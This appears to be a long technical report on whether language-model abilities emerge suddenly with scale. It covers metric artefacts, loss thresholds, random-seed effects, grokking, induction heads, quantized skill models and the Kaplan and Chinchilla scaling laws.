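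Like the graphs, the measure depends on which model sizes a developer trains. If the developer in this example had also trained two models with sizes between the last two, and they had scored 15% and 28%, breakthroughness would have fallen from 25 to about 4.5, even though the abilities of the original five models would be the same.

Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks. On 25 others they first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and on still others only with PaLM. On some tasks no model yet scored above chance, and 40 tasks were too noisy or irregular to classify. The type of task predicted its group poorly. Some of the earliest examples of emergent abilities were in arithmetic, yet scores rose smoothly on several simple arithmetic tasks. A forecaster in 2022 who knew only what a new task was about could therefore say little about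 how its scores would rise.

### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for many of these jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that its loss per token falls smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that the loss is (N/c)^α with α negative. The probability that the model gets one token right is then

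p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which also rises smoothly. If the test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, the score is

accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following results:

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answers right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
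| 0.97 | 74% | 0.3 |

A researcher who plotted the middle column would see an ability appear between the second and third models. The right-hand column, which describes the same answers, falls steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves quite well.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. The first model in the table gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 91% chance of getting none right. It would then look completely incapable, although it would probably get about ten right on a test of 10,000 questions.

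The researchers tested this explanation on four publicly available GPT-3 models, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On longer answers, accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact answers. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

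They had no access to most of the other models, so they used Wei's published list of emergent abilities on BIG-bench. More than 92% of these appeared under one of two metrics. Exact String Match requires the whole answer to be right, and Multiple Choice Grade gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise. This suggests that the choice of metric matters, but these two are also among the most common ways to score a language task. To know how much the metric matters, one would also need the share of smoothly improving tasks that use the same two metrics. The other 8% of the abilities appeared under other metrics, which does not show that they would remain emergent under a fair one.

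The experiments on vision models are more direct, because nobody had reported sudden abilities in such models. In one, small networks learned to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly from smaller to larger networks. When the score instead counted only images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, with a suitable cutoff it stayed near zero for the smaller networks and then rose sharply. In another, networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

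These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the published ones. The paper states that it does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Some apparent jumps may also be due to chance, according to the paper. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, or about 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million). Anyone who searches that many curves will find a few striking jumps even if all the underlying progress is smooth.

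### Does a smoother metric make the ability predictable?

One objection is that a metric that makes progress look smooth is easy to find once the results are known. Almost any curve that keeps rising can be made straight by rescaling the vertical axis, but a forecaster has to choose the scale before seeing the large model's score. Schaeffer and colleagues already knew the shape of the original curves when they used edit distance for arithmetic and another metric for multiple choice.

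This objection is only partly fair. Partial credit is an ordinary idea, and p^L also gave correct predictions about longer answers and larger tests, though all of them concerned models that already existed. When Wei replied, he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth metric could be used to predict a larger model's exact-match or multiple-choice scores, and he called the question open. Researchers have since developed methods for this, with mixed results. The best evidence on the objection is how well those methods forecast new models.

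Wei also defends the all-or-nothing metrics. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and it isn't clear why 37 should earn more credit than any other wrong number. It's equally unclear why a long calculation or a computer program should earn partial credit when one wrong token ruins the result. In the ten-token example, a user would find the first two models useless and the last one useful most of the time, so for that user the ability does emerge over a short range of model sizes.

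That is a good reason to care about exact answers, but it doesn't make the change unpredictable. A forecaster who knew that the chance of getting each token right was rising from 0.5 to 0.7 would have expected more whole answers to be correct. Also, not all users need the first answer to be right. If someone can check answers easily, for example by running a program against tests, then a model that succeeds 3% of the time can be valuable. With 100 independent attempts, it would produce at least one correct answer about 95% of the time.

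Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Wei notes that on the task of writing words in the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Wei and colleagues had also tried metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, and found the jumps at the same thresholds. The kink is better evidence than those results because, in simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that BLEU and a similar metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, are themselves sharp and can create jumps.

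For multiple-choice questions, the smooth metrics have a different weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. But this score can improve without any gain in knowledge. A model that knows nothing and puts all its confidence in one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that also knows nothing but gives each option a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, half the first model's score.

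Something like this probably happened in practice. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that as models grew, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose together, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two diverged only at a certain scale, at about the point where accuracy rose substantially. So the smooth improvement before the jump in accuracy came at least partly from models becoming less overconfident. The choice of metric therefore explains sudden gains much better on tasks with long exact answers, such as sums, than on multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

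### Thresholds in the loss

Plotting scores against model size or compute hides differences in how well models use the same resources. For instance, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's LLaMA family beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less compute because its developers used more and better training text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against loss instead. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They also tested the three main models about every 43 billion tokens during training, which gave them many more data points than the earlier graphs had.

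Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. On eight of the twelve question sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and maths word problems in English and Chinese. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The question format alone can't explain the delay, because a reading test with almost the same multiple-choice format improved from the start. The researchers suspect that the four late sets were harder.

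For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. This metric has no cutoff, and the calibration problem above doesn't affect it much. A model with no relevant knowledge assigns the correct option a probability of about 25% on average, whether or not it is overconfident. The probability stayed near chance until the same threshold as accuracy, then rose. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that a lower Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task.

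This is the best evidence that metrics did not create every jump, though it has limits. The researchers scored the maths problems only on exact answers, so p^L might still explain those two cases. The threshold of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer could not use the same number. After the threshold, scores climbed gradually as the loss fell, so someone who tested models often enough would have noticed the climb early on. But they could not have predicted from the flat scores before it when the climb would start.

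### When luck decides

Almost all of these graphs show a single training run for each model size. Training involves chance because the developer arbitrarily picks a number, called the random seed, that determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The seed hardly affects the overall loss. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it affects individual abilities by training hundreds of small models that differed only in their seed.

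In one study's main experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs split into two groups, one that mostly solved the longer sums and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually. But the most common result jumped, because at some size the successful group became the larger one.

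Suppose, for example, that a successful training run scores 90% and a failed one scores 0%, and that the chances of success at four increasing model sizes are 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%. The average score over many runs is then 4.5%, 18%, 54% and 85.5%, which is a fairly smooth rise. A developer who trains only one model of each size cannot see that average, and will most likely observe a sudden jump, with scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%. If the third run fails, the jump comes one size later.

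In the experiments, some random seeds gave nearly straight curves across model sizes while others gave abrupt ones, even with the same task and data. Breakthroughness can therefore be partly due to chance in the choice of seed.

Zhao and colleagues rescored the sums with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token in the answer, which changes smoothly if the model's probabilities do. The runs still fell into two separate groups. If the jumps came only from the original metric, the groups should have merged.

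Fully training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started with a finished one, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They reset its last layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. When they made up 10%, the copies split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When they made up more than 20%, every copy scored about 25% or higher. A model three times larger reached that level in every run with the 10% mixture.

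A score near zero on a four-option test means that the model failed to answer in the required format, so this experiment mostly tests whether a model has learned to reply with one of the letters, rather than what it knows. Resetting the last layers is also a poor substitute for training from scratch. However, the clusters were still visible in the loss on the MMLU questions, while the ordinary training loss of the same 80 models formed a single smooth hump. A forecaster who followed only the training loss would not have seen that the copies differed.

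Luck can matter more in larger models than in smaller ones. In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder rule based on word order. Models with three layers followed neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because the model had consistently learned the cruder rule, so the result of a single run was harder to predict than with three layers.

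*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* left open whether chance plays the same role when whole language models are trained from scratch. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines this using Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned the internal patterns that the task needs. These models are tiny by current standards, but none of their layers had been reset, and the jumps occurred within single training runs, so gaps between model sizes cannot explain them.

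### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. For example, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods. A plausible reason is that small models have learned neither the misconception nor the truth, while somewhat larger ones have learned the misconception because people write it so often. In some cases the score recovers with even larger models, making the curve U-shaped.

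The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, invited researchers to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and identified eleven. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al., 2023) tested PaLM on these tasks. PaLM was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. As models grew, scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one.

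The effects of some techniques also reverse as models get larger. Small models did worse when asked to write out their reasoning than when asked to answer directly, apparently because their reasoning led them to wrong answers, while large models did much better. In one family of models, training to follow instructions lowered scores at 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them at about 70 billion, although other researchers soon got the benefit in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. Tests on small models alone would have given researchers good reason to abandon both techniques.

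Wei regards U-shaped curves as some of the clearest examples of emergence, and they are difficult for the metric explanation to account for. In Schaeffer's formula, the chance p of getting each token right always rises with model size, so p^L, the chance of getting all L tokens right, must rise too. No rescaling that keeps the scores in order can turn a curve that falls and then rises into one that only rises. U-shaped curves are also worse for forecasters than flat ones, because the early trend points in the wrong direction.

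Chance can also produce a U-shape. In a counting task studied by Zhao and colleagues, the average score fell over part of the range as the models became wider, because a smaller share of runs succeeded. The average among successful runs kept rising. A researcher who saw only the overall average would have wrongly concluded that the wider models were worse at the task even when they had learned it.

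### The dispute in 2026

Both sides' original positions were partly wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that all-or-nothing scoring, small tests and widely spaced model sizes can make smooth progress look sudden, and this probably explains much of the early arithmetic evidence. It doesn't explain the thresholds that Du and colleagues found in the probability of the correct option, or the training runs that separate into successes and failures under a continuous metric. But the idea that an ability switches on at a fixed model size is also wrong, because the same ability can appear at different sizes depending on the training text and the random seed.

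The experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that forecasters should predict both the chance that a training run produces an ability and how well the model will perform if it does. In principle, they can extrapolate that chance, because it rose gradually with model size in the addition experiment. A developer could estimate it by training many small models and counting how many acquire the ability.

Doing this for the largest models is difficult for two reasons. First, developers can't afford to train them many times, so even a perfect forecast of the odds could be wrong about the one model that gets built. Second, the odds rose abruptly from zero in the addition experiment. No run succeeded until the models had three layers or, when the researchers varied the width instead, two attention heads (units that compare tokens with one another) per layer. Some runs succeeded at that minimum size, well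 below the size at which most did. Repeating a training run with different seeds can therefore reveal an ability at a smaller model size than a single run would, but below the minimum there are no successes to count.

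## How can smooth overall progress hide sudden gains?

A model's loss is an average over all the tokens it predicts, and most skills matter for very few of them. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning to add lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to almost 0. The average loss then falls by only 0.00005, compared with several units over the whole training run, so nobody would notice the change on a graph even if the model learned to add within an hour.

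This explains how a jump can go unseen, but not why a skill would appear suddenly when each training step changes the weights only slightly. Researchers have mostly studied that question in networks small enough to analyse completely.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in arithmetic tables. The networks were transformers, the design behind almost all language models, and had about 400,000 parameters. In their most striking example, the task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96, as hours do on a clock. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use its digits.

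The network trained on half of the table and got those entries almost entirely right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. The researchers called this late improvement grokking, and it is the last of the four breaks on Steinhardt's list. The loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so anyone extending that trend would have expected the network to keep getting worse.

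However, the length of the delay varied regularly with the amount of training data. On a task about combining permutations, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40% to 50%. At that rate, cutting the data from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, so grokking seems to depend more on the training conditions than on the subject.

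In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan, Steinhardt and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, making 40,000 passes through 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes.

The trained network adds by rotation. To add 100 and 50, imagine a dial with 113 marks. Turning the hand by 100 marks and then by another 50 takes it past the top to 37, which is the right answer. The network stores each number as the sine and cosine of an angle and combines two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

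cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. A single dial barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five dials that turn at different frequencies. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, but when they removed all the others instead, it did slightly better than it had with all of them in place.

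Once the researchers knew the network's method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. One measure, restricted loss, is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies. Another, excluded loss, is its loss on the training examples when it can't use those frequencies, which measures how well it could do by memorising alone.

For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised answers. From then until pass 9,400 the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with rotation, but those that remained presumably still caused errors on new pairs. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed them, and the test loss suddenly dropped. The network had therefore been building the skill for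 about 8,000 passes before an ordinary test could detect it.

This has a serious weakness as an early warning, because the researchers found the five frequencies by studying the finished network. A forecaster at pass 5,000 would not have known what to measure. Nanda and colleagues also say that they could not have predicted when the drop would come. Even closely related tasks can need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the best indicator of progress in modular addition was not the best one for multiplication.

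### Hidden progress on a parity problem

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task with no partial success to measure. The network receives a string of random bits and must predict whether the number of 1s in a few hidden positions is odd or even. With 50 bits and three hidden positions, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a guess that gets two of the three positions right predicts no better than a coin toss. The loss also stays flat for a long time before it drops, so a harsh metric can't explain the sudden gain.

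Fifteen network designs solved small versions of this problem, most of them after a long plateau. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but in a million trials no run finished much sooner than usual, which suggests that the networks were not simply searching at random until they got lucky. Measurements of how far the weights had moved from their starting values also showed steady progress during the plateau.

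They could calculate the whole process exactly for a simplified network. It splits the bits, written as +1 and −1, into three groups with one hidden position in each, forms a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the three sums. All the weights start at 1. On average, training changes only the weights on the hidden positions, and each of these grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Since all three are equal, their common value w follows

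dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t)

where t runs from 0 to 1. If each group has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant ones add random noise with a typical size of about 100, and the network's accuracy develops like this:

| Share of the time elapsed | Weight on each hidden position | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.00% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.00% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.03% |
| 99% | 100 | 66% |
| 99.7% | 300 | 99.6% |

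The growth here is self-reinforcing, so small steps produce a late jump. Barak and colleagues prove that such networks spend almost all of their training time with an error rate of 49% or more, provided there are at least three hidden positions and the strings are long enough.

When 90% of the time before the jump has passed, a tester would still need millions of questions to distinguish the network's answers from coin flips. But a forecaster who measured the right weights could predict when the jump would happen by extrapolating 1/w linearly, because 1/w equals 1 − t. For example, 1/w is 0.8 at t = 0.2 and 0.6 at t = 0.4, and a straight line through those points reaches zero at t = 1. To do this, the forecaster would have to know which weights mattered and how they grew.

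*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes similar hidden progress on other tasks, where networks gradually build useful internal features before they suddenly master a task. These networks were trained on each example only once, as language models mostly are, so they had no initial memorisation phase.

### Induction heads

Language models go through at least one sudden change that does show in the total loss. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training, looking for induction heads. These are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head favours "sat".

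This normally takes two attention heads in different layers. The first gives each token a record of the token before it, and the second uses those records to find the right place to copy from. Neither head can do this alone, which may partly explain why the skill appears suddenly.

To measure how well a model used earlier text, the researchers compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference grew to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. The extra text went from making the correct token less than 1.2 times as likely to making it about 1.5 times as likely. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never developed them and never gained much from the extra text.

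The total loss briefly fell faster than usual, leaving a small bump in a curve that otherwise kept flattening. Repetition is so common in text that learning to copy changes many predictions, but Olsson and colleagues expect the bump from a skill such as arithmetic to be microscopic on the same curve. Some predictions became worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

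The evidence that induction heads caused the change is strong for small models. When the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models gained the ability too. Removing the heads from small attention-only models, which lack some of the usual layers, eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. The researchers did not run this removal test on their largest models and had only about 15 saved versions from each training run, so the evidence for those models is only that induction heads formed at about the same time as the change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing in small transformers that had to pick the right label from examples. Before the sudden change, those networks had already learned to limit their guesses to the two labels in the examples, out of five possible labels.

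### Many jumps can add up to a smooth curve

The whole loss curve might consist of jumps like these. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that networks learn separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. In this model, a network first learns the skills that are useful most often, and how often each skill is useful follows a power law.

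Suppose that the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k², and that lacking a skill adds the same amount to the loss each time the text calls for it. For a network with the first n skills, the loss above the floor is then proportional to

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + ...

Each term 1/k² is a little smaller than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k. When those differences are added up from k = n + 1 onwards, everything cancels except 1/n. Each term is also a little larger than 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and those differences add up to 1/(n + 1). The unlearned remainder therefore lies between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n:

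| Skills learned | Unlearned remainder | Share of it that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0952 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0009995 | 0.1% |

Learning ten times as many skills cuts the loss above its floor about tenfold, and the jump from each new skill soon becomes too small to see. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to the network's size N, and the loss follows a scaling law, equal to a floor plus a constant divided by N. More generally, if the kth most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the loss above the floor is proportional to 1/N^α.

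Progress is slower per unit of text because the tenth skill is a hundredth as common as the first. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, it needs 100 times as much text to learn the tenth as to learn the first.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 parity problems whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each problem abruptly at a particular scale, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. This shows that sudden gains on individual problems can add up to smooth overall progress, although the researchers designed the data to suit this mechanism.

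Real text fits less neatly. In the Pythia models, the measured exponent α was about 0.083, so ten times as many parameters reduced the loss by only 17%. The loss on some individual tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most fell across several sizes. The researchers interpret this to mean that most predictions draw on many skills, though they concede that an underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could also be due to chance.

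They also grouped tokens according to which of the smallest model's parameters affected them, and found recognisable skills such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this agreement only weakly supports the theory. A smooth loss curve therefore provides no evidence about whether a network learns its skills gradually or in hidden jumps.

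The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which mastering one skill can trigger learning of the next. This model seems to fit published scaling laws better, though the paper does not claim that it describes them fully.

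### Combining skills

Many useful tasks need several skills at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) represents text as passages that each require a random set of skills. The paper assumes that a model's errors on comprehension questions closely track its excess loss, which is its loss above the lowest achievable level. Under a published scaling law, increasing parameters and training text tenfold each cuts excess loss by about half. Given these assumptions, the paper proves that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

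A simplified calculation shows why this is plausible. If a model fails at each of four skills 10% of the time, independently, it fails 34% of the tasks that need all four. If its failure rate on each skill halves to 5%, it fails 19% of those tasks, and if the rate halves again to 2.5%, it fails 10%. If a weak model's failure rate on each skill halves from 80% to 40%, its success rate on the combined tasks rises from 0.2% to 13%. All-or-nothing scoring produces the same kind of jump on long answers.

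The theory also implies that models can do things their training text never demonstrated. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000, far more than any training text could cover. A model that handles even a tenth of these combinations must therefore have learned to combine skills in new ways. A forecaster who expected it to manage only the combinations in its training text would greatly underestimate it.

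Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale. But their result concerns averages over random combinations of skills, and *Skill-Mix* (2023) points out that their key assumption is that text mixes skills at random. Some important combinations, such as an unusual mix of laboratory knowledge and programming, may be rare in text for reasons other than chance, and the theory does not predict when models will acquire any particular one.

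### Can anyone predict when a skill will arrive?

If skills arrive in jumps, a developer can predict the total loss without knowing which skills will produce it. Michaud and colleagues suggest predicting individual skills from how often each one would help predict the training text. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, it should learn one that is useful once per million tokens after a billion tokens, and one that is useful once per 100 million after 100 billion. These uses are easy to count for artificial parity problems but much harder to count for a skill like planning a research project, because nobody knows which tokens depend on it.

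Predicting the order in which models learn skills may be more realistic. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 saved versions of each. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that chained simple ones together. For each model, they recorded when its accuracy on each task first passed a fixed threshold. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Models usually learned the combined tasks after the simple tasks they were built from.

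The timing varied much more than the order, which fits the earlier finding that small Pythia models acquire some abilities at random points in training. The order was consistent only when the threshold was the same accuracy for every model, not when it was a share of each model's own best score.

Liu and colleagues could also predict how accuracy on a combined task would change during training without testing the model on that task along the way. They compared the model's internal activity on the task with its activity on other tasks whose learning curves they already had. These predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the researchers recorded internal activity only on questions the model answered correctly, so the method can reconstruct how a model learned a task it can already do but can't predict new skills.

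Splitting up the loss takes fewer resources. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who calculated a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. This lets a developer notice a jump in a skill soon after it starts, even without a test for that skill.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, its vocabulary shifted abruptly from fragments to real words, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The study used one tiny model and one text, and some of its measures counted only correctly spelled words, so all-or-nothing scoring could explain part of the jump.

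It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest models. They usually train on each text only once or a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorise for a long period and then grok. Barak and colleagues leave open whether ordinary language tasks involve searches like the one in the parity problem. Induction heads seem to form in large models, but within the first 1% or 2% of training, long before the abilities that most concern forecasters appear.

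Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand how a one-layer network does one kind of sum. To get a similar warning from a large model, a developer would have to know what a skill looks like inside a network before that network has it. A smaller model that already has the skill could serve as an example if the larger one learns it the same way. If no existing model has the skill, the developer has no example to base the measurement on.

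## What can small models reveal about a larger one?

Developers usually train their largest models only once. To plan that run, they train many small models and extrapolate from them. This works best for loss, which developers have predicted from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict, and researchers still disagree about how much harder.

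### Scaling laws for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss falls as a power law when the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the training compute grows. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its depth and width, had very little effect on loss within a wide range.

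A forecaster also needs to know how size and text combine. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second is the loss added by the network's limited size, and doubling N reduces it by 21%. The third is the loss added by limited training text, and doubling D reduces it by 18%. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.084 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94.

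### How a good fit led to bad advice

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the size of a model must halve its training text. Kaplan and colleagues used their power laws to recommend that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly put their extra compute into size. MT-NLG was three times the size of GPT-3, and Gopher was between them, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

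Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, all of which led them to conclude that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times as much compute should mean about 3.2 times as much of each. In one method, they trained models of various sizes at each of nine compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss at each budget. They then drew a straight line through the nine best sizes on logarithmic axes and extended it. The largest budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/190 of Gopher's. Together, the three methods implied that the best model for Gopher's budget would have only 40 to 70 billion parameters.

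To test this, they trained Chinchilla, the model in the worked example, with about the same compute as Gopher. Their formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers the loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raises it by 0.09. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every collection they tried. It also averaged 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also used a better training algorithm for Chinchilla, so the division of compute may not explain the whole difference.

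Kaplan's advice was wrong partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers lower it gradually during a run, which helps reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through longer ones, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. At small budgets, it favoured smaller models trained for longer, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really does.

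Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) trace much of the disagreement to this small scale. How researchers count parameters matters a lot there, because the table that turns tokens into numbers holds a large share of a small model's parameters but very few of a large one's.

Loss followed a power law in Kaplan's experiments, and it kept falling in the larger models that developers built on his advice. But a curve fitted to one training method can't show that another method would have been better. Anyone who extended the trend in 2021 would have underestimated what a given amount of compute could achieve.

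Hoffmann's formula also has problems. For a model with 67 billion parameters, it recommends 4.1 trillion tokens, while the first method Hoffmann's team used recommends 1.5 trillion. The team also noticed that the line through the best sizes bends slightly, so small and large models give different forecasts. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data, found the published margins of error implausibly narrow and fitted the constants again. Their results still supported scaling size and text equally, but the floor rose from 1.69 to about 1.82. That increase is about half the gap between Chinchilla and a perfect model under the original formula. The two versions therefore give roughly similar predictions for models like Chinchilla but very different estimates of how much room for improvement is left.

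### How small can the models be?

Several researchers have concluded that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are too small for reliable scaling laws. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute the unreliability to poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested those laws on a model with 268 million. For each size, they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, and kept the best result. They couldn't see a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations per size. With 64 they could, but it extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

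Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. Of randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. If a researcher tries only a few settings, the smallest models will tend to fall furthest short of their best, which makes loss seem to improve faster with size than it does. But small runs take little compute. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

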